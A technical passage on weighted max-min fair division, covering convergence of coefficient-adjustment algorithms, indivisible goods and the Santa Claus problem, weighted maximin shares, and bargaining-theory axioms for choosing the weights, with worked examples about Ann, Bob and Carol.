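Step 4 subtracts a multiple s of the distance from the average, αᵢ − s(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average ratio. If s stays at 0.1 in the example, Ann's coefficient goes from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, and g goes from 6.5 to 6.45, 6.4 and back to 6.5. At 0.65, Ann gets everything. Her ratio is then 5 above the average, so her coefficient drops to 0.15, Bob gets everything, and g jumps to 8.5. Dall'Aglio and Di Luca warn about this kind of swing. The steps have to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the search could stall before it reaches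 the minimum.

Their convergence proof for g assumes that any piece with value for one player has value for all. For the ratios and the lower bound, they also require that no two players value the parts of any piece in the same proportions. Homogeneous goods violate this condition. However small the steps are, Ann and Bob's utilities keep jumping between corners of the frontier and never settle at (70/11, 70/11). A simpler version of the algorithm that stops only when all the ratios are nearly equal would therefore never stop in this example.

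Dall'Aglio and Di Luca test the method on five players who divide a cake, represented by the interval from 0 to 1. Each player values the whole cake at 1. One values all parts equally, two prefer parts towards the left, one prefers the middle, and one prefers the right. With equal coefficients, the largest possible sum of utilities is 2.477, so the first upper bound is 2.477/5 ≈ 0.495. The algorithm stops when the bounds are within 0.001 of each other. Each player then gets a piece worth about 0.404 to them, about twice one fifth of the cake's value.

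The same procedure handles unequal weights. Suppose the player who values all parts equally and the one who prefers the right form a pair with weight 2. The pair's utility counts each part of the cake at the value of whichever member values it more. The pair gets 0.926, and the other three players get half of that, 0.463 each. The other three also gain, because the pair can reach a given joint utility with less cake.

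Dall'Aglio and Di Luca suggest that an impartial referee could run the procedure with real people. The referee proposes the division with the largest sum, the players report how much they value their pieces, and the referee adjusts the coefficients and proposes a new division. A few rounds would be less precise than the computer's dozens of steps, but the referee could use the bounds to tell how far the proposal could be from the best one. The referee would need to know how each player values every part of the cake, and the players would have to report honestly. Dall'Aglio and Di Luca leave open how fast the algorithm is in general.

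### An exact method for three players

When three players divide homogeneous goods, the max-min solution lies on one of the frontier's flat faces. Dall'Aglio and colleagues find this solution by moving from one face to the next.

They draw a triangle with one player at each corner and plot each good as a point, closer to the players who value it more. Another point represents the sum coefficients, with coordinates proportional to their reciprocals. Three segments run from this point to the sides, each directly away from one corner, and cut the triangle into three regions. Each player gets the goods in the region around their corner. Two players contest any good on the segment between their regions, and all three contest any good at the point where the segments meet.

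Each face of the frontier corresponds to a position of this point with enough contested goods to form a flat surface. With k goods there are at most k(k + 1)/2 faces, or 210 for twenty goods. The algorithm starts at any face and compares its value of g with those of its neighbours. If any neighbour has a lower value, the algorithm moves to the one with the lowest. Because g is convex, a face with a lower value than all its neighbours has the lowest value of any face, so the algorithm can stop there. A second version uses the slope of g in each direction to choose the next face.

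Suppose Carol joins Ann and Bob and values the apples and the bread at 5 each. With equal weights, the frontier has three faces:

| Contested goods | Value of g |
|---|---|
| apples, by all three players | 4.76 |
| bread, by all three players | 4.22 |
| apples by Ann and Carol, bread by Bob and Carol | 3.93 |

The third face borders the other two, and the walk reaches it in one step from either and stops there. Its coefficients are 35/107 for Ann, 30/107 for Bob and 42/107 for Carol, and both goods have a price of 210/107.

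Within the face, requiring equal utilities determines how to split the contested goods. Each player's utility is 420/107, or about 3.93. Ann gets 65 per cent of the apples, Bob gets 56 per cent of the bread, and Carol gets the rest of both.

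## Goods that cannot be divided

The methods for linear utilities usually split at least one good to bring the players' utilities into line with their weights, which is impossible when every good is a whole item, such as a piano or a house. There are then finitely many allocations, so the achievable set is a finite set of points. The weighted max-min rule can still reach every Pareto-optimal allocation that gives everyone something, but the weighted sum rule can miss some of them.

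Suppose Ann and Bob inherit a piano and a desk. Ann values the piano at 6 and the desk at 4, and Bob values them at 7 and 3. Four allocations hand out both items:

| Ann gets | Bob gets | Utilities (Ann, Bob) | Smallest ratio, weights (1, 1) | Smallest ratio, weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | nothing | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| piano | desk | (6, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| desk | piano | (4, 7) | 4 | 2 |
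| nothing | both | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |

All four are Pareto-optimal, since Bob's utility rises from each row to the next while Ann's falls. But (6, 3) does not maximise any weighted sum of their utilities. Its sum is at least as large as that of (10, 0) only if 3α_Bob ≥ 4α_Ann, so Ann's coefficient can be at most 3/4 of Bob's. Its sum is at least as large as that of (4, 7) only if 2α_Ann ≥ 4α_Bob, so her coefficient must be at least twice his. No pair of coefficients satisfies both conditions. Optimisation researchers call such a Pareto-optimal point unsupported.

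The point (6, 3) lies below the line from (4, 7) to (10, 0), which passes through (6, 4.67). A lottery that gives Ann both items with probability 1/3 and only the desk otherwise could reach (6, 4.67) on average. Bob would then have a one in three chance of getting nothing, which is a reason to prefer the unsupported allocation (6, 3).

The max-min rule selects (6, 3) with weights (2, 1) and (4, 7) with equal weights. If Bob's weight is 1 and Ann's is r, with r between 4/7 and 2, the smaller ratio is 3 at (6, 3) and 4/r at (4, 7). These are equal at r = 4/3, so the rule chooses (4, 7) below 4/3 and (6, 3) above it. The rule can select the other two allocations only if one player's weight is zero.

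### Weight regions

The weights that select a given allocation form its weight region. Helfrich and colleagues work out the geometry of these regions for finite sets of outcomes. They minimise the largest product of multiplier and cost, but their results carry over directly when all utilities are positive, because maximising the smallest uᵢ/wᵢ is then the same as minimising the largest wᵢ/uᵢ, with the weights as multipliers and 1/uᵢ as the costs.

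Every weight vector has at least one Pareto-optimal solution, so the regions of the Pareto-optimal points cover the whole weight simplex. Each region also has a nonempty interior. At weights w = u, only the utility vector u solves the problem, and because there are finitely many allocations, the next-best value is lower by a positive margin. Small enough changes in the weights therefore don't change the solution.

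With two players, each region is an interval of values for Ann's share of the total weight. At the boundary between the intervals of two neighbouring points, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's equals the ratio of the lower of Ann's two utilities to the lower of Bob's. For the points (6, 3) and (4, 7), this ratio is 4 to 3.

With three players, a region need not be convex. Helfrich and colleagues show this with four points, which correspond to utilities of (2, 6, 3), (3, 6, 2), (3, 3, 3) and (6, 3, 2). The table gives each point's smallest ratio at three weight vectors, with the middle vector halfway between the other two.

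| Weights | (2, 6, 3) | (3, 6, 2) | (3, 3, 3) | (6, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.24, 0.72, 0.04) | 8.33 | 8.33 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| (0.24, 0.59, 0.17) | 8.33 | 10.17 | 5.08 | 5.08 |
| (0.24, 0.46, 0.30) | 8.33 | 6.67 | 6.52 | 6.52 |

The allocation (2, 6, 3) is a solution at the weights (0.22, 0.74, 0.04) and (0.24, 0.46, 0.30) but not halfway between them. At the first weights, it ties with (3, 6, 2) because the second player's weight is large and both allocations give that player 6. At the midpoint, it loses to (3, 6, 2) because the first player's utility is only 2. At the second weights, it wins because the third player's weight has grown and (3, 6, 2) gives that player only 2. The example doesn't depend on the tie. If (2, 6, 3) gave the second player 6.3 instead of 6, it would win outright at the first and second weights and still lose at the midpoint.

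The regions are star-shaped, however. Each has a centre from which the straight line to any other point of the region stays inside it. The centre is the utility vector u itself, scaled to add up to 1. To see why, suppose u is a solution at weights w, and let player i have its smallest ratio. Any rival allocation v gives some player j a ratio of at most uᵢ/wᵢ, so vⱼ ≤ uⱼ. Now replace w by the mixture (1 − θ)w + θu. The largest value of weight divided by utility under u is still player i's,

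(1 − θ)wᵢ/uᵢ + θ,

and player j's value under v is

(1 − θ)wⱼ/vⱼ + θuⱼ/vⱼ,

which is at least as large in both terms. So v still does no better than u.

Helfrich and colleagues also prove that if one player's weight rises while the others keep their proportions, the weights that select a given allocation form a single interval. So once an allocation stops being selected as Ann's weight increases, it does not return.

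They interpret the size of a region as robustness, because an allocation with a large region remains the choice under many different preferences between the objectives. In the inheritance, (4, 7) is the solution when Ann's share of the weight is at most 4/7, and (6, 3) is the solution when it is at least 4/7. With weights of (2, 1), Ann's share could fall from 2/3 to 4/7 before the outcome changed.

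The share of the simplex that an allocation covers does not measure its merit, and like the weights, it depends on the units of utility. If Ann multiplied all her reported values by ten, the switch would come at a ratio of 40/3, and the allocation that gives her the desk would cover 93 per cent of the simplex instead of 57 per cent.

### Why the best allocation is hard to find

There are 2ᵐ ways to allocate m items between two players, more than a million for twenty items. All of these allocations can be Pareto-optimal, for example when both players value the items at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

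Finding the best allocation is NP-hard even with equal weights, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same sum. Each number becomes an item that two players both value at that number. If the numbers add up to 2S, the smaller of the two players' utilities can reach S exactly when such a split exists, so a fast method for max-min allocation would also solve the splitting problem quickly.

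For two players, the problem is hard because the values can be very large numbers. If Ann's values are whole numbers, an algorithm can go through the items one at a time and record the most utility Bob could have for each utility Ann could have. In the inheritance example, the record after the piano is (0, 7) and (6, 0). After the desk, it is (0, 10), (4, 7), (6, 3) and (10, 0), which is the whole frontier. A thousand items worth 10,000 to Ann in total take about ten million steps. With more players, the record needs a dimension for every player but one and soon becomes too large.

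In practice, a solver can often handle indivisible goods. *LP Solvable Models for Multiagent Fair Allocation Problems* (Lesca and Perny, 2010) uses the floor version of the problem and requires every amount to be 0 or 1. One of its examples assigns five conference papers to three reviewers, with two reviews per paper and at most four papers per reviewer. The assignment with the largest total utility gives the reviewers 14, 11 and 7. Another gives them 10, 11 and 10, which lowers the total only from 32 to 31. This second assignment solves the max-min problem, because giving every reviewer at least 11 would need a total of at least 33, above the maximum of 32.

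When the number of players is fixed, fast algorithms can come as close to the optimum as desired. In *Approximate Solutions To Max-Min Fair and Proportionally Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Rothe (2017) build a short list of allocations such that, for any possible allocation, one on the list gives each player at least 1 − ε times as much utility. The algorithm tries a grid of minimum utilities for all players but one, and guesses each player's most valuable items. It assigns the remaining items with a linear program that may split them, then discards the split pieces, which are few and worth little compared with the guessed items.

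The list does not depend on the weights, so it can be computed once and used for every weight vector. But the method is slow in practice, despite its theoretical speed. With two players and ε = 0.1, it guesses up to 40 items for each player, and the bound on the number of guesses grows like m⁸⁰.

NP-hardness rules out a fast exact method only if P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. Researchers used a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to estimate how slow exact methods must be. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true, must be exponential in the number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the running-time bounds that relied on it lost their support. The NP-hardness of max-min allocation did not depend on it.

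Many of the lost bounds have close replacements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for transferring bounds to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. For two players with identical values, the textbook reduction from 3-SAT produces a number of items k proportional to the length of the formula. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have ruled out any algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than k. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out powers of k^0.99, or k to any other fixed exponent below 1. This bound is only slightly weaker than the old one, and trying every allocation takes 2ᵏ steps.

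### The Santa Claus problem

Bansal and Sviridenko imagined Santa Claus distributing gifts so that the least happy child is as happy as possible. Some authors use the name "Santa Claus problem" for any max-min allocation of whole items with equal weights. Others, including Boehmer and Huang (2026) in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*, reserve it for the special case in which each gift is worth the same amount to every child who wants it and nothing to the others.

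Exact solutions are hard to find, so researchers look for algorithms that guarantee an approximation factor. A factor of 4 means that the smallest utility is always at least a quarter of the best possible minimum. Bezáková and Dani proved in 2005 that, when players may value the same item differently, guaranteeing any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard.

One approach is to solve the divisible problem first and then round. This is easy with Andelman and colleagues' loop-free allocations. In each connected part of the graph linking players to the goods they hold, one player is chosen as the root, and each shared good goes to its holder nearest the root. A player's path to the root starts with a single good, so nobody loses more than their share of one good.

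This works well when every item is small compared with what each player is due, but it works badly for the inheritance. With weights (2, 1) and divisible items, Ann would get the desk and half of the piano, for utilities of (7, 3.5). If Ann keeps the desk, giving the whole piano to her or to Bob leads to (10, 0) or (4, 7), with a smallest ratio of 0 or 2. The best allocation gives Ann the piano and Bob the desk, for utilities of (6, 3) and a smallest ratio of 3.

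Similar rounding works better for the reverse problem of scheduling jobs on machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The rounding lengthens the schedule by at most the length of one job, and the best schedule is at least as long as that job, so the result is within a factor of 2 of the best. The main reduction in *Santa Claus meets Makespan and Matroids* (2023) turns any fast scheduling algorithm with a factor of 2 − 1/α, where α is at least 2, into one for max-min allocation with a factor barely above α. A factor of 1.9 for scheduling would give a factor of about 10 for max-min allocation. Nobody has found a fast scheduling algorithm with a constant factor below 2.

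Most recent progress relies on a stronger linear program, the configuration LP. For a target T, it assigns each player probabilities that sum to 1 over bundles worth at least T to them. For each item, the probabilities of all bundles containing it, across all players, can sum to at most 1. Any actual allocation that gives everyone at least T satisfies these conditions, so the largest feasible T is an upper bound on the optimum. If two children each value a single gift at 1, the ordinary linear program splits the gift and gives a bound of 1/2. The configuration LP gives 0, the true optimum, because any positive target would require both children to get the whole gift with probability 1.

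When players' values differ freely, this bound can still exceed the true optimum by a factor of order √n. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm with a factor of order √n, removing the last logarithmic term from earlier results. This is the best possible factor for algorithms whose guarantees are proved by comparison with this program. An older algorithm by Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna has a factor of order m^ε for any fixed ε above 0, but its running time grows as ε shrinks. Its guarantee is better unless there are vastly more items than players. Both guarantees are still far from the hardness bound of 2.

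The special case with fixed gift values is much closer to settled:

- The configuration LP exceeds the optimum by a factor of at most 3.4, as Boehmer and Huang proved in November 2026, improving on 3.534. Chan, Tang and Wu have an example where the factor is at least 2.
- The best fast algorithm that constructs an allocation has a factor of 4, due to Cheng and Mao.

The proof of 3.4 uses a graph with a dot for each sufficiently valuable bundle that a child could receive, and joins two dots when their bundles belong to different children and share a gift. A topological theorem then guarantees that one bundle can be chosen for each child so that no two share a gift. The theorem gives no method for finding this choice, so the result yields an estimate of the best smallest utility that can be computed quickly, but not an allocation that attains it.

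Unequal weights are handled as before, by dividing each player's values by their weight. The guarantees for values that differ freely between players still apply, because the divided values are another set of such values. The factor of 4 does not carry over directly, because a good with one fixed value now has different values for players with different weights.

Chen and colleagues also obtain a factor of order √n for subadditive utilities, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. They prove, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that no algorithm asking only polynomially many questions about the players' values can guarantee a factor much better than √n, even if each utility is the maximum of several additive functions.

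### The weighted maximin share

A player can also use the rule to work out what to expect. Player i imagines that everyone shares player i's own values and applies the weighted max-min rule to that imagined problem. The weighted maximin share is the resulting best ratio multiplied by player i's weight:

WMMSᵢ = wᵢ × the maximum over divisions (B₁, …, Bₙ) of the minimum over j of uᵢ(Bⱼ)/wⱼ.

*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods to Asymmetric Agents* (Farhadi, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the weighted maximin share, in which the weights are entitlements. With equal weights it becomes Eric Budish's maximin share, which is the value of the worst bundle when the player divides the items as evenly as possible.

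In the inheritance with weights (2, 1), the best division by Ann's values gives her the piano and Bob the desk. The ratios are 6/2 and 4/1, and the smaller is 3, so her share is 2 × 3 = 6. The same division is best by Bob's values, with ratios 7/2 and 3/1, so his share is 1 × 3 = 3. The allocation (6, 3) gives both exactly their shares, while (4, 7) gives Ann less than hers.

Farhadi and colleagues show that when goods cannot be divided, replacing a player of weight 2 with two players of weight 1 can change the other players' shares. Suppose two players have weights 1 and 2, and the first values five items at 4, 4, 4, 3 and 9. Bundles worth 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 3 + 9 = 16 match the weights exactly, so the first player's share is 8. With three equal players, some bundle is always worth 7 or less, so the first player's share is then at most 7.

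Each player computes a share separately, so it may be impossible to give every player their full share at once. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang found a case with three players where no allocation does this, even though the weights are equal. Researchers therefore ask what fraction of their share every player can get. For a given set of items, finding the largest such fraction is a weighted max-min problem with the shares as weights.

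When players have equal weights, the best known guarantee for any number of players is 7/9 of each player's maximin share, due to Huang and Zhou. For three players, Feige, Sapir and Tauber give an example where every allocation leaves someone with at most 39/40 of their share. In November 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues proved in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* that the guaranteed fraction approaches 1 as the number of players, n, grows. Feige and Grinberg independently proved the same conjecture. The guarantee stays below 1 for large n, however, because some examples fall short by an amount of order 1/(log n)².

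Unequal weights change this completely. Farhadi and colleagues prove that no guarantee better than 1/n is possible. A version of their example for two players gives Ann a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 99:

| Item | Ann's value | Bob's value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 49.5 |
| B | 99 | 49.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Ann's share is 1, since she can imagine taking A and leaving B to Bob. Bob's share is 99, since he can imagine taking A and B and leaving C to Ann. But Ann values only A and B, and if she gets either one, Bob has at most 50.5, about 51 per cent of his share. With n players, a similar construction pushes the fraction towards 1/n.

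A simple procedure achieves 1/n. The players take turns picking their favourite remaining item, in order of weight from largest to smallest, until none are left. The bad example depends on a player with a tiny weight who puts a huge value on one item, as Ann does with B. If no item is worth more to any player than that player's share, Farhadi and colleagues guarantee everyone at least half of their share. In their experiments with eBay bids, there was usually an allocation that gave everyone their full share.

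Full shares are also possible for some simple kinds of utility. Earlier work showed this when every item is worth 0 or 1 to each player. *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Teh, 2026) extends the result to collections that include unwanted items, as long as each player has one number a such that every item is worth a, 0 or −a to them. The result no longer holds if players may assign a second positive value, even with two players and three items.

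Better guarantees are possible when every item is a chore, or unwanted task, than when the items are goods. *Constant Weighted Maximin Share Approximations for Chores* (2025) proves that a single constant factor works for any number of players and any weights, so the chores can always be assigned without anyone's burden exceeding that multiple of their share. Wang and co-authors had already found the exact factor for two players, about 1.366. *Improved Weighted Maximin Share Guarantees for Indivisible Chores* (2025) guarantees a factor of about 2.064 for three.

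The AnyPrice share is a different benchmark that avoids the 1/n barrier when many players have small weights. Each player gets a budget equal to their fraction of the total weight, and an opponent sets item prices that add up to 1. The share is the value the player can guarantee by buying the best bundle they can afford. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents*, prove that everyone can have their full share if the budgets add up to at most 1 − ε and each is small enough. A cap of order ε²/log(1/ε) on each budget is sufficient, and no cap much larger than ε works in every case.

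## How the weights are chosen and what they mean

Every Pareto-optimal allocation that gives everyone something solves the weighted max-min problem for some weights. Someone who picks the weights after seeing the allocations can therefore justify any of these, and the rule excludes only wasteful allocations. The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler made the same complaint about the max-min criterion in 1978, noting that any Pareto-optimal allocation is a max-min choice under suitable utility functions.

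Weighted max-min can also reproduce the outcome of another rule, John Nash's 1950 bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the utilities. On Ann and Bob's frontier, this product rises along the flatter segment to 6 × 7 = 42 and falls along the steeper one, so Nash's solution is (6, 7). Weighted max-min with weights (6, 7) gives the same solution, but these weights are just the utilities at that solution, so they add no information.

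The objection no longer holds when something other than the outcome determines the weights. Suppose Ann and Bob commit to weights (6, 7) and then a second unit of bread arrives. The max-min rule with these weights gives them (8.4, 9.8), while Nash's solution gives them (7, 12.25), which is the max-min solution for weights (4, 7). The two rules agreed before the extra bread arrived and disagree afterward, so committing to weights does rule out some outcomes. The content of a weighted max-min rule therefore comes from how people choose the weights, and each method of choosing them relies on disputable premises.

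Nash's weights can be described without circularity. For Ann and Bob, they are the only positive weights for which the max-min rule and the unweighted sum choose the same point after each utility is divided by its weight. The weights are 6 and 7, and the point is (6, 7). If a small move from (6, 7) changed the two utilities by percentages that added up to more than zero, it would raise their product, which is already at its maximum. Since the achievable set is convex, no allocation can therefore have a larger value of u_Ann/6 + u_Bob/7. This sum is 2 at (6, 7), about 1.43 at (0, 10) and about 1.67 at (10, 0). Its coefficients are one divided by the weights, so both players have equal budgets in the market that supports the allocation. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, credits John Harsanyi with first showing, in 1959, that such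 a rescaling exists.

Harsanyi also extended the idea to games in which subgroups can cooperate. Samet (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions*, contrasts Harsanyi's rescaling factors, which are derived separately from each game, with the weights of an egalitarian solution, which are given in advance.

### Weights fixed in advance

Kalai kept the weights the same for every bargaining problem that a group might face. Carvalho states the theorem that singles out these proportional solutions, in a version improved by Alvin Roth. It concerns convex, compact achievable sets in which players may discard utility, and it has five axioms:

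- **Homogeneity.** Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number multiplies the outcome by that number.
- **Strong individual rationality.** Every player gets a positive utility.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options other than the chosen one leaves the choice unchanged.
- **Individual monotonicity.** If new options appear, but the options that leave player i with nothing stay the same, player i does not lose.
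- **Continuity.** A small change in the achievable set makes only a small change in the outcome.

A solution satisfies all five axioms if and only if it always chooses the point where one fixed ray leaves the achievable set. The reason is easiest to see if we replace individual monotonicity with a stronger axiom, under which nobody loses when the achievable set grows. Let w be the solution's choice when the players share a total utility of 1. By homogeneity, its choice when they share a total of t is t × w. Now take any other achievable set S, and let t × w be the point where the ray through w leaves it. The part of S in which the utilities add up to at most t contains t × w and lies inside the problem of sharing a total of t, so the solution chooses t × w from it too. Adding the rest of S cannot make anyone lose, so every player i gets at least wᵢt. If utility can always pass between players,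 t × w is the only vector in S that gives everyone this much, so the solution must choose it.

The group's choice in one simple problem therefore determines the weights, and the axioms require the same weights in all other problems. If Ann and Bob would split a total of 9 into 6 and 3, their weights are (2, 1) in every problem.

Carvalho proves that continuity follows from the other axioms when utility can always pass between players, and gives an example in which continuity fails. The example uses one weight vector if Ann can have her highest possible utility while Bob gets a certain fraction of it, and another vector otherwise. Suppose the two vectors are (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.5). If bread is worthless to Ann, she can have her maximum of 6 while Bob has 5.4, so the solution is (6, 5.4). If all the bread is worth 0.01 to her, she reaches her maximum only by taking everything, so the second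 vector applies and Bob's utility drops to about 3.

*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) characterises the same family by how the agreement responds when the players' fallback position changes. Its axioms require, among other things, that a player's payoff falls strictly when another player's fallback improves, and that the agreement stays the same when the fallback moves towards it. With weights (2, 1), for example, Ann and Bob can first settle on an interim deal worth (2, 1) and then bargain over the rest. They still end at (7.78, 3.89), because the interim deal lies on the same ray.

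Fixed weights make sense only if utilities are comparable between people. Rachmilevitch describes two views in bargaining theory on whether they are. In Nash's view, a utility scale records one person's preferences, including those between gambles, and its unit is arbitrary. In the other view, best known from Kalai's work, the numbers have a common meaning, such as how much money each person would pay for a share. A problem with the money scale is that rich people usually pay more for the same benefit, so their numbers are larger and equal weights give them smaller bundles.

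Samet shows why one cannot simply add independence of units to the other attractive axioms. Two players must agree on how to share a total utility of 2, and they split it equally, for (1, 1). They also choose (1, 1) in a smaller problem where neither can have more than 1, by independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a third problem the limit is

1.5 × u₁ + 0.5 × u₂ ≤ 2.

This is the first problem in different units, so the solution must be (0.67, 2). If the players face the second and third problems together, the combined limit is 1.5 × u₁ + 0.5 × u₂ ≤ 4. This is the third problem at twice the size, so the solution must be (1.33, 4). But the two separate solutions add up to (1.67, 3), which is also on the boundary of the combined problem. Another of Samet's axioms, conditional additivity, requires the combined solution to be the sum of the separate ones whenever that sum is on the boundary,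 so the solution would also have to be (1.67, 3), which is a contradiction.

Giving up independence of units removes the contradiction, and Samet proves that only the equal-weight egalitarian solution then satisfies efficiency and the remaining axioms. The weighted version differs only in that when a group must agree unanimously on how to share a sum, its members divide it in proportion to their weights instead of equally.

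A weight of 2 for Ann can mean that she has twice as strong a claim as Bob, or that her utility numbers are twice as large as they should be for a fair comparison. Samet takes the second reading and calls the asymmetry between players only apparent, since the right choice of units removes it. The formula is the same in both cases, so anyone who defends a weight has to state which meaning they intend.

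### Weights from each player's best outcome

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, took the weights from the bargaining problem itself. Each player's weight is the highest utility the player could get without leaving anyone below the disagreement point. When a group divides goods that nobody owns beforehand, this is the player's value for the whole stock. If Ann doubles her utility numbers, her weight doubles and the allocation stays the same. Ann and Bob both value the whole stock at 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal weights and a utility of 6.36 each.

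The table compares it with three other rules. The equal-loss rule makes each player fall short of their best outcome by the same amount. The last column shows the results, in Ann's original units, when she doubles her numbers.

| Rule | Original numbers | Ann's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (6.36, 6.36) | (4, 8) |
| Equal loss | (6.36, 6.36) | (7.33, 4.67) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.36, 6.36) | (6.36, 6.36) |
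| Nash | (6, 7) | (6, 7) |

Ann's larger numbers count against her under equal weights and in her favour under equal losses. Rachmilevitch reports a theorem that connects the first three rows. For two players, Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only solution that is independent of units and always gives each player at least the smaller of what equal weights and equal losses would give them. This is a reason to accept the solution even for people who think utilities are comparable but disagree about which comparison is fair.

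Rachmilevitch also gives independence of units a moral reading. If the numbers do measure willingness to pay and different problems involve different people, independence of units means that a person's share should not depend on how intensely the other person wants the good overall.

The drawback of independence is that the weights change with the set of options. A larger achievable set can leave a player with less, which never happens under Kalai's fixed weights. Options that nobody chooses can also affect the solution. Suppose a new regulation bars Ann from holding more than half of the bread. She held only 1/11 of it, so the old outcome is still available. But her best outcome is now 8, and the weights become (8, 10). The solution moves to (5.71, 7.14), so Ann loses about a tenth of her utility even though she was already well below the limit.

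Interim deals have a similar effect. If Ann and Bob first agree on half of the solution, (3.18, 3.18), and then bargain from there, Ann can gain at most 5 more and Bob at most 5.23. These maximum gains become the new weights, and the final outcome is (6.31, 6.45) instead of (6.36, 6.36). Nash's solution and Kalai's solutions do not change when players bargain in stages like this.

With three or more players, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can leave goods unused. In the earlier example, Ann wants only the apples, worth 2 to her, and all of the bread is worth 10 to Bob and 8 to Carol, so the weights are (2, 10, 8). Bob and Carol can't both get more than half of their best outcome, so the common ratio is 1/2 and the solution is (1, 5, 4), with half of the apples left over. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, proposed using leximin on the scaled utilities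 instead. This gives Ann the rest of the apples, and the solution becomes (2, 5, 4). Imai proves that this is the only solution satisfying five axioms: efficiency, symmetry, independence of units, a limited form of individual monotonicity, and independence of irrelevant alternatives whenever the players' best outcomes stay the same.

Dividing by a person's best outcome removes the units, but that does not by itself make equal ratios fair. Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, assumes that utilities are comparable and argues that dividing by the best outcome can still be right, because people may be responsible for how much they can achieve. Suppose two people divide some capital and use it to produce goods for themselves. If one is more productive because of talent or rich parents, the other should receive more capital in compensation. But if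 they had the same talents and opportunities and one worked harder to acquire skills, Nakamura argues that the division of capital should reflect this.

Suppose Ann can produce at most 3 units with all the capital and Bob can produce at most 1. Let each player's weight be this maximum raised to a power p between 0 and 1. Nakamura suggests this family of weights for future study.

| p | Weights (Ann, Bob) | Capital (Ann, Bob) | Output (Ann, Bob) |
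|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 25%, 75% | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 0.5 | (1.73, 1) | 37%, 63% | 1.10, 0.63 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 50%, 50% | 1.5, 0.5 |

With p = 0, Ann receives no credit for her productivity and gets less capital because of it. With p = 1, they get equal amounts of capital and each keeps the result. The argument for p = 1 requires that differences in talent are negligible and opportunities were equal. Nakamura states both conditions, but they are hard to check outside carefully chosen cases.

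Nakamura's axioms show how much of the rule follows from this view of responsibility and how much from a concern for the worst off. The responsibility axiom requires that a person who becomes able to achieve twice as much receives twice as much. Four more axioms, which are technical or widely accepted, require some efficiency, equal treatment of the players, continuity, and independence of irrelevant alternatives when all players have the same best outcome before and after the options shrink. Together, the five axioms imply that the rule maximises some function of the scaled utilities uᵢ/bᵢ, where bᵢ is player i's best outcome. They do not determine which function, and even Nash's solution satisfies them.

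The max-min rule needs an additional axiom, adapted from the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose that all players have the same best outcome and that two options differ only for two players. In the first option, one of them is worse off and the other better off than either is in the second. If a rule chooses the first option, it must also choose the second. Adding this axiom leaves only the max-min rule on scaled utilities.

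Two milder axioms lead to a family of compromises instead. One requires the choice to shift by the same amount when everyone gains the same amount, and the other requires that a mixture of two chosen outcomes, if it is available, is also chosen or improved upon. Both apply only when all players have the same best outcome. These rules solve

maximise, over all allocations, the minimum over α in A of α₁u₁/b₁ + … + αₙuₙ/bₙ,

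where A is a symmetric, closed and convex set of sum coefficients that add up to 1. If A contains all such coefficients, the smallest sum puts everything on the player with the lowest ratio, and the result is max-min. If A contains only equal coefficients, the result is the sum of scaled utilities. A planner who is more averse to inequality has a larger set A.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not quite a member of this family, because it requires equal ratios even when that wastes goods. Nakamura proves that for two players, if the efficiency axiom is weakened to weak Pareto optimality, the only solutions that satisfy the axioms are the members of this family and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Whether the same holds for three or more players is open.

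### Utility measured along a ray of bundles

Both kinds of weights depend on more than how the players rank bundles. Suppose we replace Ann's utility with its square, divided by 10 so that the whole stock is still worth 10. She ranks all bundles as before, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes. Measured by her original utility, Ann's outcome rises from 6.36 to 7.11, while Bob's utility falls to 5.06. On Nash's view the solution should change, because the squared utility describes someone more willing to take risks. But if we only observe choices between bundles, both utilities describe her equally well.

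Pazner and Schmeidler measure how well off each player is by λᵢ, the fraction of the whole stock that the player finds exactly as good as their own bundle. A player with λᵢ = 0.6 is indifferent between their bundle and 60 per cent of every good. The rule makes the smallest λᵢ as large as possible.

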